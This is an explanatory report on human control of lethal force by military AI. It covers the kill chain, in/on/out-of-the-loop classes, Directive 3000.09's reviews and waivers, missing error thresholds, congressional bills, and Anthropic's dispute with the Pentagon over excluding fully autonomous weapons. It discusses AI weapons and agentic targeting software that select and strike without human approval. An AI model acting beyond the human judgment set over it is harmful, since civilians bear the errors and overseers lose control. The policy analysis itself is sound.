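# Human approval of lethal force by military AI, and the evidence needed to relax it

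## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of a weapon?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for more than forty years, mostly for shooting down missiles and destroying radars. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the range of targets they could attack. Software can now recognise vehicles, buildings and people in camera images, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read intelligence reports and suggest what to strike. American commanders promise that a human will still make the final decision, and some AI developers forbid the use of their models in weapons where no human does. Both positions depend on having a "human in the loop", a phrase people use for several different arrangements.

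### One attack, step by step

Suppose an enemy crew drives a lorry-mounted missile launcher out of hiding. American doctrine divides an attack on such a short-notice target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes each step. The "target" step contains two decisions, selecting and approving, which this section treats separately.

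1. Detect. A sensor picks up something that may be a target. Commanders have already acted by this point, because they chose which kinds of target matter and where to look.
2. Identify. Analysts or software turn more sensors on the object until they know what it is and exactly where it is.
3. Track. Sensors hold the launcher in view. If they lose it, the team has to identify it again and perhaps find it again.
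4. Select. Staff settle on this launcher as the thing to attack, and match a weapon to it.
5. Approve. Staff check the launcher against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that say when troops may use force). They estimate the harm to people nearby, then ask whoever holds the authority for permission.
6. Strike. The team confirms that the target is hostile, and the weapon's operator receives the order and fires. Some weapons let the operator abort in flight and others do not.
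7. Assess. Sensors examine the result, and commanders decide whether to attack again.

A human can act at each of these steps, but in practice the steps overlap, and the whole sequence may have to finish within minutes. According to the doctrine, selection and approval can take longest because they involve so many checks, though an armed aircraft that finds the target itself may complete them without lengthy coordination. An air commander can delegate approval authority to the director of an operations centre, and the centre can pass it to an aircrew, along with criteria the crew must confirm are met before releasing a weapon. The human who approves a strike may therefore be a commander with a full staff or a pilot working from a short list of conditions.

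### The three legal duties

The law of armed conflict imposes three duties in any attack, whatever the weapon. Their standard written form is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military law includes all three duties.

Distinction means that attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the former. Attackers also must not target soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

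Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality requires attackers to hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they expect to gain. The law sets no ratio, so someone has to judge each case, for example by weighing a launcher's importance that day against the likely harm to a family in the house beside it.

Precaution means taking every feasible step to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing a weapon and timing that reduce the harm, giving a warning where circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong or the harm would be excessive.

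Distinction applies mostly to identifying and selecting targets, and proportionality mostly to approving the attack. Precaution applies to every step up to the strike. A person who approves each attack can judge the particular launcher on the particular road, but a person who activates a weapon that will find its own targets has to make the same judgements in advance, about targets nobody has yet seen.

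### In, on and out of the loop

The loop terms describe who does the selecting and approving, and what a human can still do afterwards.

| | Who selects the target | Who approves each attack | What a human can do once the weapon is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A human, or a machine that proposes the target to a human | A human | Depends on the weapon; sometimes nothing after launch |
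| Human on the loop | The machine | Nobody | Watch, and stop it |
| Human out of the loop | The machine | Nobody | Nothing |

Even in the last row of the table, a human has decided to use the weapon and has usually decided where, for how long and against what kind of target. The table leaves out detection, identification and tracking because a machine can do all three with a human still in the loop.

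The US Defense Department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), commonly called Directive 3000.09, instead classes weapons as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous or autonomous. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" guided missiles. With some of these, the operator selects a ship and launches the missile towards it, and the missile's seeker locks on in flight. The Department of Defense still counts this as semi-autonomous because trained crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. A human is in the loop,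 but the missile makes the final identification alone, and there may be no way to correct it.

An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a human watches and can intervene. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980, works this way in its automatic mode. It detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire without an order for each shot, because a missile skimming the waves leaves only seconds to react. The Department of Defense exempts defensive systems of this type from the senior review it requires for most autonomous weapons, if they fire only at objects, not people.

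The usual example of a fully autonomous weapon is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. It has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and according to Just Security this arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The directive's glossary strengthens the case by requiring a "specific target group" to be something like one particular formation of tanks rather than a general class of targets. "Any radar that transmits in this area" is a general class, so someone who launches a Harpy on those terms has not selected its target in the directive's sense.

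The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so the Phalanx counts as autonomous even with a human on the loop. But the directive's glossary does not define "fully autonomous", the phrase that developers and journalists prefer. A contract that forbids fully autonomous weapons could therefore be interpreted as either allowing or forbidding a supervised gun.

### What is new, and what is only permitted

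Weapons that fire by themselves are old, but the older ones responded to very simple cues. An object closing on a warship at the speed of a missile is almost certainly a missile. A radar signal is good evidence of a military target, though civilian airports use radar too. Using a camera to tell a soldier from a farmer with a tool over one shoulder is much harder, and meeting the three legal duties depends far more on getting that identification right.

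A weapon's class depends on more than its engineering. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups. Anduril markets them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that the operator makes the final decision on each target the drone finds. A change of orders or software settings could move the same drone from one class to another, and an observer on the ground would see no difference.

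This is one reason claims about autonomous weapons in combat are hard to check. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked retreating fighters with no link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that it was autonomous. The evidence on Russia's V2U is also thin. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), contradicts itself on Russia's progress. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest, but a few pages later it says Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first claim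 fits the public record better.

### Recognition software and general models

The term "military AI" covers two quite different kinds of software. The first runs on the drone and does only one task, such as marking the tanks in a video frame and giving each a confidence score. Its developers train it for that task on labelled images. CSIS reports that target recognition and navigation aids of this sort are already routine in Ukraine. They help a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the radio link. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones carried software that could keep them flying towards those targets without a signal.

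The second kind is the general model, such as a large language model, which is not trained for a single task like finding tanks. It takes in reports, messages and images on almost any subject and produces text, plans or instructions for other software. It fits most naturally in a headquarters, at the selecting step, well before anyone launches a weapon. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such product, built from AI agents, which are models that carry out chains of actions towards a goal. Scale AI, an American company, uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps.

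In *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says the Pentagon made heavy use of AI to plan strikes in the war with Iran. He says planners now ask the software which targets are the right ones, what to attack them with, and how to assemble the attack. When human staffs do this planning, they check one another's work. Clark worries that nobody can see how the software reached its answer.

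The large AI developers sell this second kind. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of Claude, the company's general-purpose model, in fully autonomous weapons. An exclusion written for self-guiding drones may do little to restrict a model that ranks targets for an officer.

### Where decision support ends and a weapon begins

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a human who decides. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so it appears to exclude a program on a headquarters server that produces target lists. If the same ranking function is built into a missile launcher, the directive applies. This distinction follows from an old way of thinking that Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, calls weapon-centred, in which the destructive power is in the hardware and people decide when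 and how to apply it.

Bondar and Mande propose defining an autonomous weapon as anything that, once activated, can pick targets and attack them with no further human action, whether it is a munition or a program that gives munitions their orders. They argue that the directive's own test is about the human's role, not what the machine is made of, and that the decision to strike is moving from the drone into software that directs many drones at once. Their proposal seems right for software that gives drones their orders by itself, but its effect on decision support is less clear. Under the definition as written, a program whose every recommendation goes to an officer for approval is still not an autonomous weapon. But CSIS also says that the directive would then cover "any agent operating inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include that program and much else.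 The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill addresses decision support more directly. It would have the Pentagon write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, without calling such software a weapon.

In Just Security, Tan argues for a narrower change, which would keep the three classes but define their boundaries more precisely. One unclear boundary is what counts as a specific target group. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive's rule against general classes forbids targeting "any tank", but it does not settle whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original group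 would answer for an unlawful strike on a straggler. The other unclear boundary concerns agentic software, which fits none of the three classes well.

The argument matters in practice because a White House memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", has never been clearly defined, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. Officials have still misread it. In 2021 a US colonel who worked on drone defences said that policy required a human to authorise each engagement, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said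 this was wrong.

Tighter wording would still leave one problem with decision support. Under the directive, a weapon may find, identify and prioritise targets and still count as semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control of the decision to select. An officer who accepts forty proposals in ten minutes meets that condition on paper, just as one who studies a single proposed target for an hour does. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave this warning at a Washington hearing in September 2026. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the risk of inadequate review.

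## What do the rules require before a weapon may choose its own targets?

American policy allows weapons that choose their own targets, but the armed services must test them and design them so that humans can exercise judgment over their use. Most kinds also need approval from senior officials twice. These requirements come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

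### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

Under the directive, designers must build every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording doesn't specify when they must exercise that judgment. A commander might do so hours before an attack, by checking that a stretch of sea holds no civilian ships, setting an area and a time limit, and switching the weapon on. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase to mean that humans must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, after which it may operate by itself.

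The rest of the document supports Sayler. Several pages set out how officials approve autonomous weapons, and those pages would have no purpose if a human had to approve each strike.

Pentagon statements have blurred what the rules require. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news site NOTUS, quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The phrase "in the loop" does not occur in the directive's 2023 text. Perhaps the official was describing current American practice. In July 2026 Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, although the Pentagon had never explicitly ruled out doing so. But a practice is easier to change than a rule, and the directive would allow this one to change with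 a handful of signatures.

Just Security describes the "appropriate" level of judgment as a calculation of risk that accounts for the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. A ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile would need a different level of judgment from a drone with an hour to search a town. Whoever authorises, orders or operates the weapon must also use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, so people remain legally responsible even when the weapon picks the target.

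### What the tests have to show

Before a weapon enters service, engineers must verify that it matches its specification and validate that it does its intended job. The military must also test it during development and again under realistic operational conditions. These checks and tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, that it is robust enough to minimize failures and the damage they cause, and that it will finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended.

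If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Suppose a commander gives a drone one hour to hunt missile launchers inside a ten-kilometre square, and a launcher drives out of the square as the drone approaches. The drone may request permission to follow, but if jamming has cut its radio link, this rule requires it to stop. The directive has no separate rule for lost communications. Its glossary only lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, alongside decoys, coding errors and human mistakes.

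The directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the display, see the weapon's status, tell their own actions from the machine's, and switch functions on and off by a clear procedure. The relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology and data behind the weapon. This is hard to achieve with modern recognition software, because its developers often cannot explain why it labelled one image a tank and another a tractor. The directive qualifies this requirement with the word "appropriate", as it does the requirements for safety, tamper protection and cybersecurity.

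For AI in particular, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. Once a weapon has passed its first operational trials, the service must check after each software change that critical safety features still work. If a change puts the system into a new "operating state", the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order further trials of that state. The director's office has lost many of its civilian staff since 2025, according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency. The service must also watch for changes in the battlefield that would make old test results unreliable.

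These duties apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials who each helped build a different military AI project. Some of the projects identify targets, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

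The ten projects are a small sample from more than 300, some were at an early stage, and not all are weapons. The principles in question come from a 2021 memo that officials treat as guidance. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow the department's AI ethics principles and its responsible-AI strategy, and weapons that need senior review must have a monitoring regime before they are fielded. The division that teaches programme teams about responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to fix this but had not done so by October 22.

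### Two reviews, and who signs them

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Two of the officials are the same both times. In a large programme, formal development starts at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a particular design. In smaller programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review.

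| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | The equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed them to exercise it |
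| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design minimises failures, and design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Safeguards and monitoring are in place, and engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

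The first review relies on plans and the second on results, so officials can stop a bad idea before the money is spent and still see test data before soldiers get the weapon. A working group with members from the testing, legal, policy and AI offices supports both reviews.

An approved weapon must go through the process again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". This matters for AI because a developer may retrain a recognition model every few weeks, and each new version could behave differently on some type of vehicle while looking the same on a summary sheet. The service that owns the weapon makes the first judgment about whether to resubmit it, and can ask the working group for advice.

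Commanders in the field may not switch a drone from semi-autonomous to autonomous operation just because its software allows it. The directive forbids them to use or modify a weapon in a way that requires senior review unless senior officials have approved it for that use.

### The exemptions and the waiver

Four classes of weapon skip the senior reviews.

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
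- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships, aircraft or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects.
- Operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again firing only at objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on objects, such as a jammer.

The third class may become the most important as uncrewed fleets grow, because it lets one machine defend another without senior review, provided that a human can intervene. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and human judgment, as well as other procurement rules.

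Under a separate list of exclusions, the directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or any autonomous system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion seems to cover most headquarters software.

In a case of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The waiver covers only those reviews, so the testing duties and the requirement that humans be able to exercise judgment still apply. But without the reviews, nobody outside the programme has to confirm that the tests took place or were adequate. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts.

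### The presidential memorandum and the missing update

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed on about September 3. The memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year.

The instructions for the update require the armed services to adopt AI deliberately and say that the systems must not interfere with the chain of command. The new version must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which favours fast adoption and calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The instructions do not mention human judgment over the use of force, although the memorandum's opening section criticises foreign rivals for using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".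 The memorandum's clauses on suppliers belong with the discussion of the AI developers' exclusions.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about another update, because the armed forces want weapons that work. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona was more worried and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what changes the Pentagon was considering. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS published its article.

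News searches in December 2026 found no public text of an updated directive, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can examine. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy could stay secret even if the directive is published. An earlier defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but not to tell the public. If the Pentagon issued the update on time, those committees should have heard about it by early October.

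The memorandum contains three other orders that could affect how well the Pentagon tests autonomous weapons. The first gave White House officials 90 days to write a plan for giving national security agencies enough computing power. The plan "should include" a range for testing AI, if Congress provides the money. The second gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, or until about October 3, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. The Secretary must act through the director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in codes and computer security, and the order gives particular attention to "high-security AI systems". The resulting methods may therefore be better at detecting tampering with a model than at measuring how often it misidentifies targets, for example by mistaking a bus for a troop carrier.

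The third order directs agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This makes reliability research official policy, which is useful backing for anyone who hopes to make autonomous weapons safer. But the order sets no budget, programme or target, so an agency could satisfy it with very little work.

### What Congress has added

Congress supervises the directive mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and has so far asked for information. The 2024 act introduced the briefing on changes to the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have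 a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that section 1061 does not require a second notice if the Pentagon extends a waiver past its estimated end date, and that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the yearly report. They suggest regular updates on any waiver that runs past that date or has no end date. Even with those updates, the committees would learn only about what had already happened. In an urgent case, troops could have used the weapon for weeks before anyone in Congress read the notice.

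The drafts of the 2027 act go further. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility, with procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Those procedures would help investigators after a bad strike, but the policy would not require the person they identify to have approved the particular target.

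The Senate committee's draft is much more detailed. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also bar the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The incident reports could be the most useful of these measures, because they would let legislators compare failures in service with the results of planned tests.

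Putting the directive's central phrase into a statute would prevent a president or defence secretary from deleting it by memorandum, but it would not make the phrase any clearer. NOTUS notes that the Senate text does not spell out what human judgment would look like, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the directive's waiver would survive alongside the new rules. Horowitz is relaxed about the update but thinks Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans are central to decisions on the use of force.

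Detailed law also has a drawback. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months. Basumallik and colleagues propose that a strict law expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review it. That seems a fair answer to Rounds, as long as the protections do not lapse because Congress is busy.

The HALO Act, a separate bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on June 8, 2026, takes another approach to keeping standards stable. It cites the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so it would still refer to that version if the department later weakened the strategy.

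The House and Senate rules described above were still proposals in December 2026, when the 2027 defence act was close to completion but not yet law. The House had passed its version on July 22, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers published versions that day. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that any final provision on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from the drafts.

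One practical measure did reach the negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 217 covers a national repository of test facilities and regional test hubs. According to an earlier House Armed Services Committee summary, the repository would list government, university and commercial sites where the armed services could test weapons. More test sites would help, whatever standard the weapons have to meet.

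### Legal review and international standards

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the closest thing to an international test for new weapons. When a state that has joined the protocol develops or acquires a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined, but its own policy requires legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 applies them to both new and modified weapons.

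Lawyers reviewing a radar-hunting drone such as the Harpy could approve it for use over open desert against a known air-defence network but forbid it near a civilian airport, whose radar it might also attack. The legality of such a weapon depends on where and how troops use it, so a useful review includes operating limits. A weapon that nobody can aim reliably at military targets is unlawful, and if it uses recognition software, lawyers cannot judge its reliability without test data showing how often the software errs. Article 36 does not specify an acceptable error rate or a test method. Each government reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result.

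Britain's policy looks much like the American one. The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", a standard about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The ministry's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, followed in November 2024. It turns general principles such as responsibility, understanding and reliability into duties for the teams that build and run military AI, and makes named senior people answerable for them. Britain has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, while the Pentagon has made no equivalent promise.

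NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and reducing bias. Its reliability principle is close to the Pentagon's, which calls for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. This usefully ties claims of reliability to a stated purpose, but NATO left member states to decide what test result counts as a pass.

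Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013 under a treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group works by consensus, so one country can block a text. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Just Security judged in July 2026 that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A definition that covers the Phalanx could lead to a ban on guns that many navies rely on, while one that requires a machine to act with no human supervision at all would exclude nearly every existing weapon.

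After US President Trump and Chinese President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement. Bessent's words could mean that a human must approve every strike, or only that an officer must switch on an autonomous weapon, with no further involvement. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to the stricter reading.

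### How reliable is reliable enough?

None of these rules gives an acceptable error rate. Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works, and its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The glossary adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not specify any thresholds.

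An error rate alone is not enough, because the number of wrongful attacks also depends on how many civilian objects the weapon encounters. Suppose tests show that a drone's software mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian lorries for a missile launcher, and that the drone attacks anything it identifies as a launcher. It would attack a lorry about once in 100 flights over a desert road where it passes ten lorries per flight, but about twice per flight over a motorway where it passes 2,000, if it carried enough weapons. A usable standard would have to specify how many wrongful attacks are tolerable in a given place over a given period, and how sure the testers must be of their estimate.

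It would also have to define what counts as a mistake. The directive defines an unintended engagement largely as an attack on something the commander or operator did not mean to target, and includes harm to bystanders beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. If outdated intelligence lists a clinic as an ammunition store, and the weapon destroys the building its operator chose, the weapon has arguably performed as intended, so a record of unintended engagements could omit the strike.

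In section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, Congress required the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. As Basumallik and colleagues observe, Congress set no performance thresholds and left most of the choices to the department. The assessment requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department. A targeting model used by a few dozen specialists could therefore be exempt, however many strikes it helped to plan.

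There are good reasons not to write a single figure into law. A gun that shoots at incoming missiles and a drone that looks for lorries near a village have different targets and put different people at risk, so a number that suits one would not suit the other. But the Pentagon could set a limit for each weapon, in each set of conditions, before testing begins. The current directive lets officials see the test results before deciding what is acceptable. They would make that decision under a defence secretary who told the department in January 2026 to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The instruction appears in an AI strategy that Basumallik and colleagues quote.

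## Why have AI developers excluded fully autonomous weapons, and does that make room for safety research?

Anthropic forbade the military to use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons because it judged them too unreliable. It did not call such weapons wrong in principle, and it offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable. The Pentagon rejected the limit, did not take up the offer, and shut Anthropic out of its supply chain. Other developers sold the Pentagon similar models on looser terms. So far the exclusion has led to two court cases and no known joint research on weapon reliability. A narrower contract term might leave more room for that research.

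### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted those limits for a long time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

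That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. The AI strategy he issued that day, which also ranked slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", requires "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the developer can't add limits beyond those in the law. Directive 3000.09 lets the armed services field autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so "any lawful use" includes them.

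Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The directive puts the under secretary in charge of work on reliability thresholds. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations.

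Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

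### An exclusion that says "not yet"

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 to let Anthropic's models run fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He added that the weapons need oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today". Lifting the exclusion therefore depends on both more reliable models and these safeguards. Amodei did not say what error rate would be low enough, which tests would count, or who would judge the results.

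He refused domestic surveillance for a different reason. He called it "incompatible with democratic values", and a more accurate model would only make that problem worse. Better engineering could remove his stated objection to autonomous weapons, but not the objection of someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill.

Anthropic also had moral and political motives. The company told the court that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". In a January essay, Amodei had discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons together and called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A government could turn a weapon on its own citizens even if the weapon never misidentified a target. If Anthropic takes that danger seriously, good test results alone might not persuade it to lift the exclusion.

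The exclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. His definition would probably allow a Phalanx gun with a sailor watching it. The contract's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", is vaguer. Neither wording clearly covers decision support, and Amodei listed operational planning among the uses he was proud of.

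Anthropic's reported entry in a drone contest fits this reading, since a company with a moral objection to military autonomy would probably not have entered. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had entered a $100 million Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms during the dispute. According to its unnamed sources, Claude would have turned a commander's orders into instructions for the drones, but would not have chosen targets or decided when to fire, and humans could have monitored the drones and stopped them. The Pentagon did not pick the proposal. However, the entry also shows that a model excluded from fully autonomous weapons can still do work closely related to them, since a customer could connect the same swarm to someone else's targeting software.

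Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work directly with the Pentagon on research to make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, "but they have not accepted this offer". He gave no budget, plan or list of tests, so outsiders cannot tell how substantial the offer was or whether the Pentagon had good reason not to accept it.

Anthropic has replaced its models since February and announced Mythos, a more capable one, in April. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), published in September, still reports the company's position that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. This repeats the February judgement without new evidence. Anthropic does not appear to have published tests of its newer models on targeting tasks, so nobody outside the company can say whether they are closer to being reliable enough.

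### Why the Pentagon fought a limit on something it said it did not want

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote on X on February 26 that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He said it asked only to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes. If the department did not want such weapons, it should have lost very little by accepting the exclusion.

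Part of the explanation is that "human involvement" can mean only that a person switches the weapon on. Parnell's statement could be true even if the Pentagon used Claude in a weapon that chose its own targets.

The larger issue was who decides how the military can use AI models. In a post on February 27, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. About an hour earlier, President Trump had written that Anthropic wanted the military to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

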